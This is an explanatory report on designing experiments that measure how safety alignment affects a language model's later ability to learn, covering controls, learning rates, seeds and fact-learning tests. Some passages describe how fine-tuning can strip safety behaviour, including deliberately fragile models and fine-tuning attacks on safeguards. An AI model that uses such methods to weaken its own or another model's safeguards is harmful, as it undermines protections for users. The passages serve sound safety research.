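# Measuring Whether a Language Model Can Still Learn After Safety Alignment

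## What a plasticity cost is and why it matters

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. What it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Before release, developers usually put a model through safety alignment, which trains it to refuse harmful requests and follow safety rules. Safety alignment changes the weights, and any later training starts from the changed weights. The model may then learn new material more slowly, or less well, than it would have without the safety training. Plasticity is how readily a trained model learns new material when someone trains its weights further, and this shortfall is the plasticity cost of safety alignment.

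### How developers train a model

In pretraining, a model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At each step, the training program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions were. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small distance the other way. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a pretrained model, using a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. It can update all the weights or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. LoRA reduces the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with a small drop in quality, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

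Supervised safety training fine-tunes a model on requests paired with the responses that developers want, such as a question about building a bomb paired with a refusal. The model learns to imitate these responses. Other methods learn from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) describes DPO as a classification problem in which the model learns to tell the preferred response from the rejected one. Developers often run supervised training first and a preference-based method afterwards.

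### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who worry about safety alignment's effects on a model may be asking what the model lost immediately, whether its safety will survive later training, or how well it can still learn. Each question needs its own measurement.

The immediate loss is the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it with a score on tests of general ability:

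alignment tax = score before alignment − score after alignment

The model gets no further training between alignment and the second test. The reported results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, show that the tax varies widely between tests. After supervised training on 10,000 safety examples, the model's score on StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, rose from 56.59 to 97.27. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 67.28 to 57.12, a tax of 10.16 points. The tax was only 1.07 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers the model gained 1.28 points, a negative tax. When DPO replaced supervised training, the tax on IFEval grew to 26.06 points. Meta had already tuned this model to follow instructions, so the figures measure the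 tax from one more round of safety training, not from safety alignment as a whole.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found a similar spread after training with a variant of DPO. Performance stayed within five points of its earlier level on an extraction task, fell slightly on a task involving JSON (a structured data format), and fell sharply on a routing task. These results may not carry over to safety-critical tasks. Some researchers use the term "safety tax" instead, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses it to cover both the loss of general capability and the work of implementing a safety method.

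Separate research examines whether a model stays safe after fine-tuning, which it often does not. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that even harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, so organisations take that risk each time they customise a model. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested ways to preserve safety training while models learned grade-school mathematics, sentiment classification and coding. These studies focus mainly on the old behaviour and treat the later training as a threat to it.

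Plasticity cost concerns the new material itself. To measure it, researchers take the safety-tuned model and a control, give both the same later training, test both on what that training taught, and subtract:

plasticity cost = control's score after later training − safety-tuned model's score after the same later training

A suitable control is the neutral control, which researchers make by training the starting checkpoint (the saved weights from which safety alignment began) on harmless data without safety content, for as many steps as safety alignment took. Suppose they then train both models on fifty invented facts about a fictional town, which were in neither model's earlier training data. After 200 steps, the neutral control answers 40 of 50 test questions correctly and the safety-tuned model answers 35, so the plasticity cost at that point is 10 percentage points. This gap could close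 by step 1,000 if the safety-tuned model only learns more slowly, or it could persist.

A good result on one of these measurements does not imply a good result on another. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained several versions of the same models, varying only the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They then fine-tuned each version and scored it on the new task. For one OLMo-2 model with a billion parameters, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss after pretraining, but 0.3, which gave a slightly higher loss, led to the best average score after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks. This experiment varied pretraining, not safety alignment, but it undermines the assumption that a model's present score predicts how well it will learn.

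Retention is also a poor guide to plasticity. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) trained different parts of small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on synthetic tasks. Parts that learned less of the new material did not reliably retain more of the old. Whether a model keeps its refusals through fine-tuning may therefore not show how well it is learning.

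The word "plasticity" adds to the confusion. Sun and colleagues use it to mean the capacity to acquire the safety constraints themselves, and their method, orthogonal gradient projection, tries to limit the damage to older abilities during that training. Han and colleagues use the word much as this report does, but safety alignment is one of the twelve tasks on which they measure it, so on that task a model counts as more plastic if training on safety examples makes its outputs less harmful. A reader who finds "safety" and "plasticity" in the same abstract should check whether the paper measures how safety training affects later learning or how well a model learns safety.

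Sivapiran and Uddin use "plasticity" in the relevant sense when they write that instruction tuning reduces a model's plasticity for further adaptation, but they offer this as background and do not measure it. In their experiments, code alignment produced larger relative gains in pretrained models than in instruction-tuned ones, but the pretrained models also started lower and had more room to improve.

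### Why tests of a fixed model cannot show how well it learns

Most evaluations are static, meaning that the evaluator scores a model's answers without changing its weights. Two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still learn at very different speeds, even if each has only two weights.

Suppose the model multiplies its input by its two weights, so that f(x) = a·b·x. One copy has (a, b) = (1, 1) and the other has (10, 0.1). The product is 1 in both cases, so both copies return x for every input x, and we can't tell them apart by their outputs.

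Now train each copy for one step on the same example. Write g for the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to a is g·b, and the slope with respect to b is g·a. A gradient step of size η therefore replaces a with a − ηgb and b with b − ηga. Multiplying the two gives:

new product = ab − ηg(a² + b²) + η²g²ab

For a small step the last term is negligible, so the product changes in proportion to a² + b². This sum is 1 + 1 = 2 for the first copy and 100 + 0.01 = 100.01 for the second, so the same example changes the second copy's product about fifty times as much.

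Suppose the input is 1, the correct answer is 2, and the loss is half the squared error, so that g = −1 for both copies. With η = 0.001, the first copy's product rises from 1 to about 1.002 and the second copy's rises to about 1.100. A stronger response does not always help. With η = 0.02, the first copy reaches 1.04, while the second overshoots to about 3.0, which is as far from 2 as where it started. The response also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common training rule that rescales the gradient for each weight, would change the products on its first step in proportion to a + b, which is 2 for the first copy and 10.1 for the second.

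The descent lemma in optimisation theory, which *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (2025) sets out, is a general form of the same point. If the loss is smooth and the step is small enough, each gradient descent step lowers the loss by at least half the step size times the squared length of the gradient. In the two-weight model that squared length is g²(a² + b²), which contains the same factor a² + b² worked out earlier.

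Researchers have used this to speed up training. They move a network's weights to another setting with the same loss and a larger gradient, then continue training from there. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) searches for the setting that increases the gradient most. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2023) shows that the speedup lasts beyond the first few steps and reduces the total time to convergence.

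*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to safety. It defines a model as aligned if it never produces any response from a specified list of forbidden responses. The paper proves that a model can meet this standard and then fail it after a single gradient update, even one on harmless data. It also proves that no black-box test, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, can certify how the model will behave after the update, even with unlimited queries.

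Bakman and colleagues then built language models that show the effect. One of them, based on Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.954 out of 1 for safe answers to 500 harmful requests, but 0.085 after one update on 32 harmless examples. The ordinary version of the same model went from 0.975 to 0.973. An update on mathematics problems lowered the specially built model's score only to 0.923, so the effect also depended on the data. They made these models fragile on purpose and do not claim that standard training commonly has this result.

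Their theorem concerns which answers a model gives after an update, not how fast it learns, so applying it to plasticity takes a short inference. As the two-weight example illustrates, many settings of the weights compute the same function but respond differently to training. The proof relies on this fact, which also implies that finding out how well a safety-tuned model learns requires training it.

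### Reasons to care about later learning

A model's knowledge stops where its training data stops. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models as frozen snapshots that lack later, proprietary or rare information. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of a coding assistant trained in January that does not know about software libraries released in March. The assistant also repeats the same mistake on a team's code, no matter how many times the team has corrected it.

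Customers also want to adapt models to their own work. AT&T runs about 40 percent of its AI workload on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tunes them on its own data, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), a Hungarian news item that relays the Financial Times. It aims to reach 70 percent within a year. Thomson Reuters continues pretraining an open-weight model on its own data and then adds several more stages of training, according to Lorica's *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026). When a company starts from a safety-tuned model, any effect that safety alignment had on the model's ability to learn carries over to the company's own training.

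AWS sells a service, Nova Forge, on the premise that heavily trained models are harder to adapt. *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* describes fully trained models as difficult to steer towards specific domains, and the service lets customers start from earlier checkpoints. The product page, *Amazon Nova Forge*, describes the pretrained checkpoint as being at its peak for learning new domains. These are a seller's claims about all training after pretraining, and safety alignment is only part of that training. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the general concern some support outside marketing, finding that GPT-style models can lose the ability to adapt efficiently to new data.

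Safety depends on a model's ability to keep learning. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, developers correct a released model by collecting feedback, fine-tuning a new version, evaluating it and releasing it. If the first round of safety alignment left the model harder to train, the correction will need more data or more training steps, or it will not work as well. Small corrections may be at a disadvantage even without this effect. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that models under fine-tuning tend to keep the patterns of larger datasets over those of smaller ones, and a safety correction uses far less data than pretraining. That finding is about dataset size, so it does not show that earlier safety alignment makes corrections harder.

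A model that learns poorly would be harder to retrain for harmful purposes, which some defences deliberately aim for, but it would also be harder for ordinary users to train. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) therefore includes trainability among its conditions for a good defence, meaning that a protected model should learn harmless tasks about as well and as fast as an unprotected one. This condition is optional because a defence could work without it, but the paper warns that people who only want to do harmless training would then be under pressure to undo the protection. For example, a hospital that could not teach a protected model its record format would have good reason to look for a version with the protection removed.

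*Alignment Pretraining* argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are easy to implement and reduce general capability only slightly. They should also consider the plasticity cost when choosing a technique, but a benchmark run straight after alignment will not measure it.

### Can prompts and retrieval do the job instead?

A serious objection is that models may not need to learn new facts through training. A user can put the facts in the prompt, or a company can set up retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Neither method changes the weights, so it makes no difference how well the model would have learned the facts through training.

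Good evidence supports the objection. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RAG consistently outperforms fine-tuning, both for facts the model already had and for new ones. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), researchers trained facts into the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters, then asked rephrased questions through the usual chat format. The model recalled 30 percent of the facts, compared with 80 percent when the fact was in the prompt.

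Commercial practice supports the same conclusion. RAG is now the default for companies that need answers about documents the vendor never trained on, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*. OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It notified developers on May 7, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, and existing active customers can run training jobs through January 6, 2027, according to a developer-forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The software company Tessl links the decision to stronger models that reduce the need for fine-tuning, while the forum poster wonders whether OpenAI wants to save money.

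Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The model that recalled 30 percent of its facts through the chat format recalled 78 percent when the test questions used the same plain question-and-answer layout as the training text, so much of the gap came from the format rather than a failure to store the facts. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns of the same confusion, because a model trained on questions and answers picks up an answer pattern along with the knowledge. OpenAI's decision also does not affect companies such as AT&T that fine-tune open-weight models.

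Retrieval can also fail to supply the right evidence. It splits documents into chunks, which can scatter the evidence for a single answer, and it returns only the highest-ranked passages, which may not include the relevant one. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes these problems as especially hard in private and fast-changing fields. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model will repeat what that passage says.

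Other material is hard to look up because it is a way of working. C3 AI, which makes business software, has a proprietary type system that does not appear in public training data. According to the company's own figures, reported by Lorica, models with retrieval alone passed 11 percent of its internal coding evaluation. Agents and tools raised frontier models to around 60 percent, but each response took roughly two minutes. Even with prompts and retrieval, then, much still depends on training when a task involves unfamiliar conventions or users need an answer quickly.

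Safety corrections are perhaps the clearest case. A developer that hosts its own model can add a new rule to the prompt, but once the weights are public, whoever runs the model writes the prompt and can leave the rule out.

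## Choosing the models to compare and the training they receive

A test of plasticity cost can build on the trainability condition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. The condition compares a protected model, M*, with its unprotected version, M, after both have trained on a harmless dataset D:

min g(M*[t₁], D) ≈ min g(M[t₂], D), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

Here g measures performance on the dataset, t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of training steps each model takes, and ε is the largest difference in steps the evaluator will accept. The formula takes a minimum, so g has to be something like a loss, where lower is better. For a test score, the minimum becomes a maximum. The protected model's best result should be about as good as the unprotected model's, after about as many steps. Suppose the unprotected model reaches 80 percent accuracy at step 400 and ε is 50. The protected model passes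 if it reaches about 80 percent by step 450.

The formula does not define "about as good", so an evaluator should also set a tolerance for the score before seeing any results. The step count also matters. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) measures trainability as accuracy on harmless tasks after fine-tuning, which alone would not show that a model needed more steps to reach the same accuracy.

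The condition is optional for a defence, but for a test of plasticity cost it is the whole point.

The paper also recommends tasks that models do badly before training and much better afterwards. Its demonstration used ViGGO, in which a model turns a sentence about a video game into a structured record. Llama-2-7b-chat began with a score of 0.1 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model can already do the task, its score after training is weak evidence of learning. If every model masters the task within a few steps, they all end up with full marks, and the scores won't reveal any loss in their ability to learn.

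### Three models from one starting checkpoint

The experiment needs three models: the starting checkpoint, a safety-tuned model made from a copy of it, and a neutral control made from another copy. With only the first two, the experimenter could find that the safety-tuned model learns worse but couldn't tell whether the safety content or the extra training steps were responsible. Extra training may reduce plasticity whatever the data contain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, report that models with excessive supervised fine-tuning often improve little during later reinforcement learning, and they attribute this to lost plasticity.

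All three get the same later training. In the earlier example of fifty invented facts, suppose the starting checkpoint answers 42 questions correctly, the neutral control 40, and the safety-tuned model 35.

| Comparison | Difference in correct answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint − neutral control | 42 − 40 = 2 | The effect of extra training on harmless data |
| Neutral control − safety-tuned model | 40 − 35 = 5 | The plasticity cost |
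| Starting checkpoint − safety-tuned model | 42 − 35 = 7 | Both effects together |

Without the neutral control, the experimenter would attribute a gap of 14 percentage points to safety alignment when the safety content accounts for only 10. Omitting the control can also lead to an underestimate. If neutral training makes a model better at learning question-and-answer material, the starting checkpoint might get only 36 right, and comparing it with the safety-tuned model would hide most of the loss in learning ability.

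All three models must come from the same checkpoint because pretraining also affects later learning, as the weight-decay experiments by Han and colleagues showed. Differences between model families can be large. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open-weight models on web text from after each model's knowledge cutoff, then asked them about later news. OLMo2-7B gained 0.09 in macro-F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that gives each type of answer equal weight, while Llama-3.2-1B's score fell slightly. Comparing a safety-tuned model from one family with a control from another would therefore mostly measure the difference between families. Öncel and colleagues call for tests on several families, which here requires building all three models in each family.

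*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a possible way to make the harmless data for the neutral control, although it used the method for another purpose. One language model rewrote short safety prompts as harmless requests with the same frame, such as "Write..." or "Explain...", and a second model kept only the rewrites that were harmless and direct. Prompts like these would give the control nearly the same kind of input as the safety-tuned model, without the harmful content.

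A refusal may be one sentence long, while a helpful answer may run to several paragraphs. If the loss covers only the answers, a control model trained on helpful answers learns from far more text than the safety-aligned model in the same number of steps. The extra text could further reduce the control's plasticity and hide part of the reduction caused by safety alignment. Experimenters can prevent this by matching the lengths of the answers.

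Training the control on the model's own answers is probably a mistake. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.2-1B had much lower harmfulness scores after fine-tuning on its own answers to a set of questions than after fine-tuning on human-written answers to the same questions. Text that a model would have produced anyway seems to change it less, so a control trained this way might stay close to the starting checkpoint and fail to show the effect of extra training.

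Another way to make a control is to leave the safety examples out of a larger training mix. *Tulu 3* (2024) did this and found that safety changed while most other skills stayed roughly the same. It measured these skills right after training, so its results are evidence about the alignment tax. Leaving examples out also shortens training unless other data replace them.

An experimenter can also vary the amount of safety training. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) aligned models with 0, 1,000, 5,000 or about 7,700 safety examples before fine-tuning them on harmful and harmless tasks. A loss of learning ability that grows with the number of safety examples would be more convincing evidence than a single difference between models with and without safety training. More examples usually mean more training steps, so each amount needs its own control model, trained for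 the same number of steps on neutral data.

### Why a public base model and its chat version will not do

Developers often release a pretrained base model alongside a chat version, and comparing the two costs much less than training new models. But the chat version has had much more than safety training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) describes an aligned model as a base model with further training in instruction following, human preferences and safety.

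Safety data can be a small part of a model's supervised training. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that the supervised stage of the open Olmo 3 models uses 2.1 million examples, of which 10,957 (about half a percent) come from the safety dataset CoCoNot and 227,579 come from a single tool-use dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the supervised stage of the Instruct model started from the Think model, which had already trained on reasoning examples. If the Instruct model learned new facts more slowly than the base model, the cause could be the training on tool use, reasoning or chat, or the total amount of training, rather than the safety data.

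A later checkpoint isn't always safer, either. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints and found that the rate of unsafe answers was higher after DPO in both main branches. It warns that the checkpoints differ in data and training objectives, so the comparison can't show that DPO caused the increase.

Public checkpoints are still useful as starting points. *Coopshift* (2026) lists 21 of them from seven model families, with a base, a supervised and a preference-trained release for each. An experimenter could apply safety alignment to one copy of a checkpoint and neutral training to another. A supervised release may already have been trained on safety examples, as Olmo 3's was, and the test would then measure the effect of additional safety training. Starting from the base model avoids that problem.

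### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

If the later training uses LoRA, the rank of the added matrices limits how much the model can change. If the rank is too low, all three models could do equally poorly, which would hide a difference in how well they learn. Öncel and colleagues found that LoRA at low ranks did slightly worse than full training on Gemma-3-1B, while higher ranks matched it. On questions about later news, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.525 with rank 128 and 0.534 with rank 256, compared with 0.540 after full training and 0.484 for the original model.

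LoRA can also create a false difference between models if the experimenter already used it for safety alignment. New LoRA matrices start with a combined effect of zero, so training begins at the checkpoint's weights. If the safety-tuned model keeps training its old matrices while the starting checkpoint gets new ones, the two differ in more than their safety training. The experimenter should first merge any old matrices into the weights and then give every model new ones of the same rank.

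Safety alignment may reduce a model's ability to learn with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning, or the reverse, so it is best to test both. If that is too expensive, the experimenter should use the method that the model's users are likely to choose and limit the conclusion to that method.

### A learning rate for each model

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Giving all the models the same rate can make the comparison unfair, because the choice of rate can decide which model appears to learn better. For example, the two copies of the two-weight model from the previous section, with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), both output 1 when the correct answer is 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step takes the second copy almost exactly to 2, but the first only to 1.02. At 0.41, one step takes the first copy to 1.99, while the second overshoots to about 42. Each copy learns the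 example in one step when trained at its own best rate.

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in classical theory, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the steepest curvature of the loss at the current weights. Safety alignment changes the weights, so it may also change the curvature and therefore the best learning rate.

Lee and colleagues compared ten versions of LoRA, some of which differ only in how they initialize their matrices. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics at learning rates spanning three orders of magnitude. The best rates for two of the versions were about ten times apart, but when each version used its own best rate, all ten reached accuracies within 0.84 percentage points of one another. Of 64 earlier papers they examined, 46 reported results at a single fixed rate, so many published advantages may reflect the choice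 of rate. Their experiments varied the fine-tuning method, not safety alignment, but using one learning rate for every model could distort a plasticity test in the same way.

Preset rates can also distort a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its preset rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning lost only 0.2 points.

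Tuning the learning rate for each model doesn't remove every difference between them. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned small models that had received different amounts of pretraining. At a fixed high rate, models with more pretraining could end up worse on the new task. Tuning the rate for each model removed some of these gaps, but on two classification tasks the models with the most pretraining still did worse. A model that tolerates only small steps may be unable to change enough to learn the task well. A gap that remains after tuning is therefore much better evidence of lost plasticity than a gap at one shared rate.

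The learning rate also affects how much a model memorises. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems using LoRA at five learning rates. At 2×10⁻⁶, the model's accuracy on its own training problems was below 70 percent after ten epochs (passes through the data). It memorised faster at 2×10⁻⁴ than at 5×10⁻⁵. At a rate as low as 2×10⁻⁶, the safety-tuned model and the neutral control might both learn too few new facts for a difference to show.

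At high learning rates, test accuracy stayed level while perplexity, which measures how improbable the reference answers are under the model, rose sharply. Ruan and colleagues call this over-memorisation. It also happened at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ when training lasted 20 epochs. Perplexity reached 16, similar to that at 2×10⁻⁴, while accuracy stayed above 70 percent.

The researchers compared a model trained for three epochs at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴ with the same model trained for ten. The longer-trained model scored slightly higher on the usual test, 76.4 percent against 75.6, but averaged lower on six other mathematics tests, 58.1 percent against 60.2. It also did worse when the researchers added a harmless introductory sentence to the prompt. Two models with equal test scores may therefore have learned in different ways, so a plasticity test should record perplexity as well as exact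 match. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference, ignoring differences in case, spacing and punctuation.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* shows that testing at a single learning rate can mislead. Its defence appeared to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour at a learning rate of 8×10⁻⁵, but the model learned it at a higher rate.

To compare the three models fairly, the experimenter tries the same range of learning rates on each, with the same number of runs. If the best rate falls at the end of the range, the range is too narrow. The experimenter should choose the rate using validation questions about the new material that don't appear in the final test. General benchmarks are a poor substitute because they can favor a different rate. When Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B at nine rates, scores on news questions peaked near 3×10⁻⁵, while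 average scores on general benchmarks were still rising at 3×10⁻⁴.

Results at a shared learning rate are also worth publishing, because many users will copy a recipe without tuning it. If a gap between the models disappears after tuning, the safety-tuned model needs different settings, and finding them takes time and money even if the model can learn just as much.

### How long to train

Training models for a fixed number of steps can reveal slow learning, but it can't distinguish a slow learner from one that will never catch up. Training until scores stop improving shows the final level, but may hide that one model took three times as long to reach it. Öncel and colleagues found that performance levelled off within the first third of training in the two models they tracked, so a single test at the end would have come too late to compare learning speed.

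The experimenter can solve this by testing each model at many points, most of them early in training, and plotting a learning curve of test score against number of steps. From the curves, the experimenter can read the gap in score at any given step and the number of extra steps the safety-tuned model needs to reach a given score, which ε limits in the trainability condition.

Many training recipes lower the learning rate gradually until the run ends, so step 200 of a 1,000-step run, when the rate is still high, isn't equivalent to the end of a 200-step run. Experimenters can hold the rate constant after a short warm-up, or do a separate run for each training length. If they train until scores stop improving, they should define in advance what counts as no improvement. Ruan and colleagues' results show that accuracy can stay flat while the model continues to change.

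### Chat template or plain text

Chat models use a template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. If the starting checkpoint is a base model, it may never have trained on this template, while the safety-tuned model has. If later training uses the template, the starting checkpoint must learn the format and the facts together. It would then appear to learn more slowly, which could hide a real loss of learning ability caused by safety tuning. For the same reason, the neutral control needs to be trained with the same template as the safety-tuned model.

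An experiment that uses only plain text can miss a loss of learning ability that appears only in chat, where most people use the model. The model described earlier recalled far fewer facts in chat than in its training layout, which shows how much the format can matter. The safest approach is to run the later training in both formats and test each trained model in both.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trains models on a mix of facts they already know and facts they don't. This helps separate two kinds of learning, because accuracy on the known facts shows how well a model has adapted to the task format, while accuracy on the unknown facts shows how well it has learned new ones. If the safety-tuned model lags equally on both, trouble adapting to the format is a likely cause.

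### Random seeds and batch order

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, including the order of the training batches and the initial values of any new weights, such as LoRA's matrices. If each model is trained only once, chance can create a difference between their results or hide a real one. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

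Fraser and colleagues measured how large these effects can be. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two general instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and tested them on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73 percent of the requests under one seed and 82 percent under another after the same four epochs. Part of this spread may have come from randomness in generating the answers, because they set the temperature, which controls that randomness, to 0.7, and even the same model gave different scores when they repeated the test at that setting.

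These scores measure harmfulness, and exact-match scores on new facts may be more or less variable. Öncel and colleagues provide a closer comparison, having retrained two models and found that scores on later news changed by 0.015 and −0.012. The average gain across their six models was 0.043. A plasticity loss of 0.01 would be hard to tell from noise in that experiment.

The noise also depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) trained models with five seeds on standard language tasks and found accuracy variances from 0.07 to 18.22, or standard deviations of about 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. An experimenter should therefore estimate the noise on the new material.

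Using the same seeds for all three models removes some of the seed noise from the comparison. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), three models scored between 68.89 and 69.05 under one fine-tuning seed and between 69.32 and 69.63 under another, so the seed made more difference than the model. The same model came first under both seeds, but the other two swapped places. Sharing seeds across models therefore doesn't remove the need for more of them.

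To draw a conclusion about safety alignment, the experimenter must repeat the alignment and the neutral training with several seeds, as well as the later training. Five later training runs from one safety-tuned model show only how well that model learns, and it may learn unusually poorly because of chance in its alignment run.

Randomness in the answers is easier to remove. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) uses greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), because testing exact memorisation requires a repeatable rule for choosing tokens.

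### What a report must state

Missing details can make results impossible to compare. Vishnubhotla and colleagues give the example of two well-known methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning, whose tests differed in the layers trained, the LoRA rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful questions and the judge. For others to repeat a plasticity test, a report should state:

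- the exact starting checkpoint, and any safety data in its earlier training
- the safety data and the neutral data, with the number of examples, the length of the answers, and the training method, steps, batch size and learning rate for each
- the scores of all three models before the later training, both on safety and on the new material
- the later training data, the format of the prompts and the part of the text that the loss covers
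- whether the later training updated all the weights or used LoRA, and for LoRA the rank, scaling and layers
- the optimiser, the batch size, and how the learning rate changed during training
- every learning rate tried for each model, the result at each one, and the rule for choosing the best
- the number of steps, the points at which the experimenter tested the models, and the rule for stopping
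- the seeds for both stages of training, and whether the models shared them and the batch order
- the decoding method, the temperature and the clean-up rules for exact match
- the score from every run, along with the averages

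## Testing whether a model learns new facts

Once the three models are ready, the experimenter can teach them new facts. Facts work well because questions about them have short answers that are easy to grade, as long as no model already knew the facts or could guess them.

### Facts that no model could know

Invented facts are the safest ones to test with. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used a program to make up 25 people with random names, such as Falekefud Rabajevu, and give each a weight, height, age, occupation, favourite colour and home town, for a total of 150 facts. Every profile follows the same sentence pattern, so the text doesn't look much like the documents a company would use for training.

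*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) uses invented text designed to resemble the web. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote 100 short premises for events that never happened and expanded each into a structured fact sheet. From each sheet it wrote 15 documents in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts, then five questions about each document, for a total of 1,500 documents and 7,500 questions. GPT-4o then tried to answer every question without seeing the document. Only 3,036 questions, about 40 percent, remained after the researchers removed exact duplicates and those it answered correctly, which shows that even questions about invented events need to be checked for repetition and guessable answers.

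A model can't use general knowledge to guess how random pairs match up. The PhoneBook dataset, which *How LoRA Remembers?* adapted, uses pairs of names and phone numbers. But the phone numbers have no meaning, so the dataset tests little beyond whether a model can store them.

Documents written after a model's training data ends are closer to what users want to teach. *FineTuneBench* used news articles from September 2024. *AutoDataBench* (2026) uses Talkie, a model whose base version was trained only on English text from before 1931, and tests it on 1,000 later facts, 100 per decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. *MixSD* (2026) warns, however, that tests built on real facts can suffer from outdated information, ambiguous names and overlap with the pretraining data.

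Whatever the source, the experimenter should ask all three models every question before the later training, and remove any question that one of them answers correctly. If only the questions that the safety-tuned model answers correctly were removed, the neutral control would start with a higher score. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) gives an idea of how many questions this check might remove. Six base models answered between 3.8 and 6.0 percent of 1,000 sampled questions correctly before any fine-tuning, and the larger models did no better than the small ones. The paper's experiments on single facts used only facts that the model did not already know.

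A model can score zero on this pre-test even if it knows the facts, because the prompt format might be broken or a safety-tuned model might refuse to answer. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) therefore also tests well-known facts from the same field as a positive control. Its base model correctly answered 0 of 324 questions about drugs approved from 2024 to 2026, but 53 percent of questions about household drugs such as Tylenol. The format worked, so the zero meant that the model did not know the new drugs.

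Experimenters should test new facts and changed facts separately, because a model could be good at adding facts but bad at replacing them, and a combined score would hide this. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) builds a separate set of documents by rewriting wiki pages with different names, dates and numbers, so that the model has to replace facts it has already learned.

### One fact in five forms

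Suppose the fictional town from the earlier example is called Velmoor and has a new bridge. The experimenter can turn one fact about the bridge into a training document and four questions:

| Form | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training document | Velmoor reopened the Tannick Bridge on Saturday after two years of work. The bridge's new designer is Ilse Korvany, who replaced the old stone arches with steel. | |
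| Direct question | Who is the new designer of the Tannick Bridge? | Ilse Korvany |
| Paraphrased question | Which engineer drew up the plans for the steel crossing in Velmoor? | Ilse Korvany |
| Reversed question | Which bridge did Ilse Korvany design? | Tannick Bridge |
| Two-fact question | In what year was the designer of the Tannick Bridge born? | 1961 |

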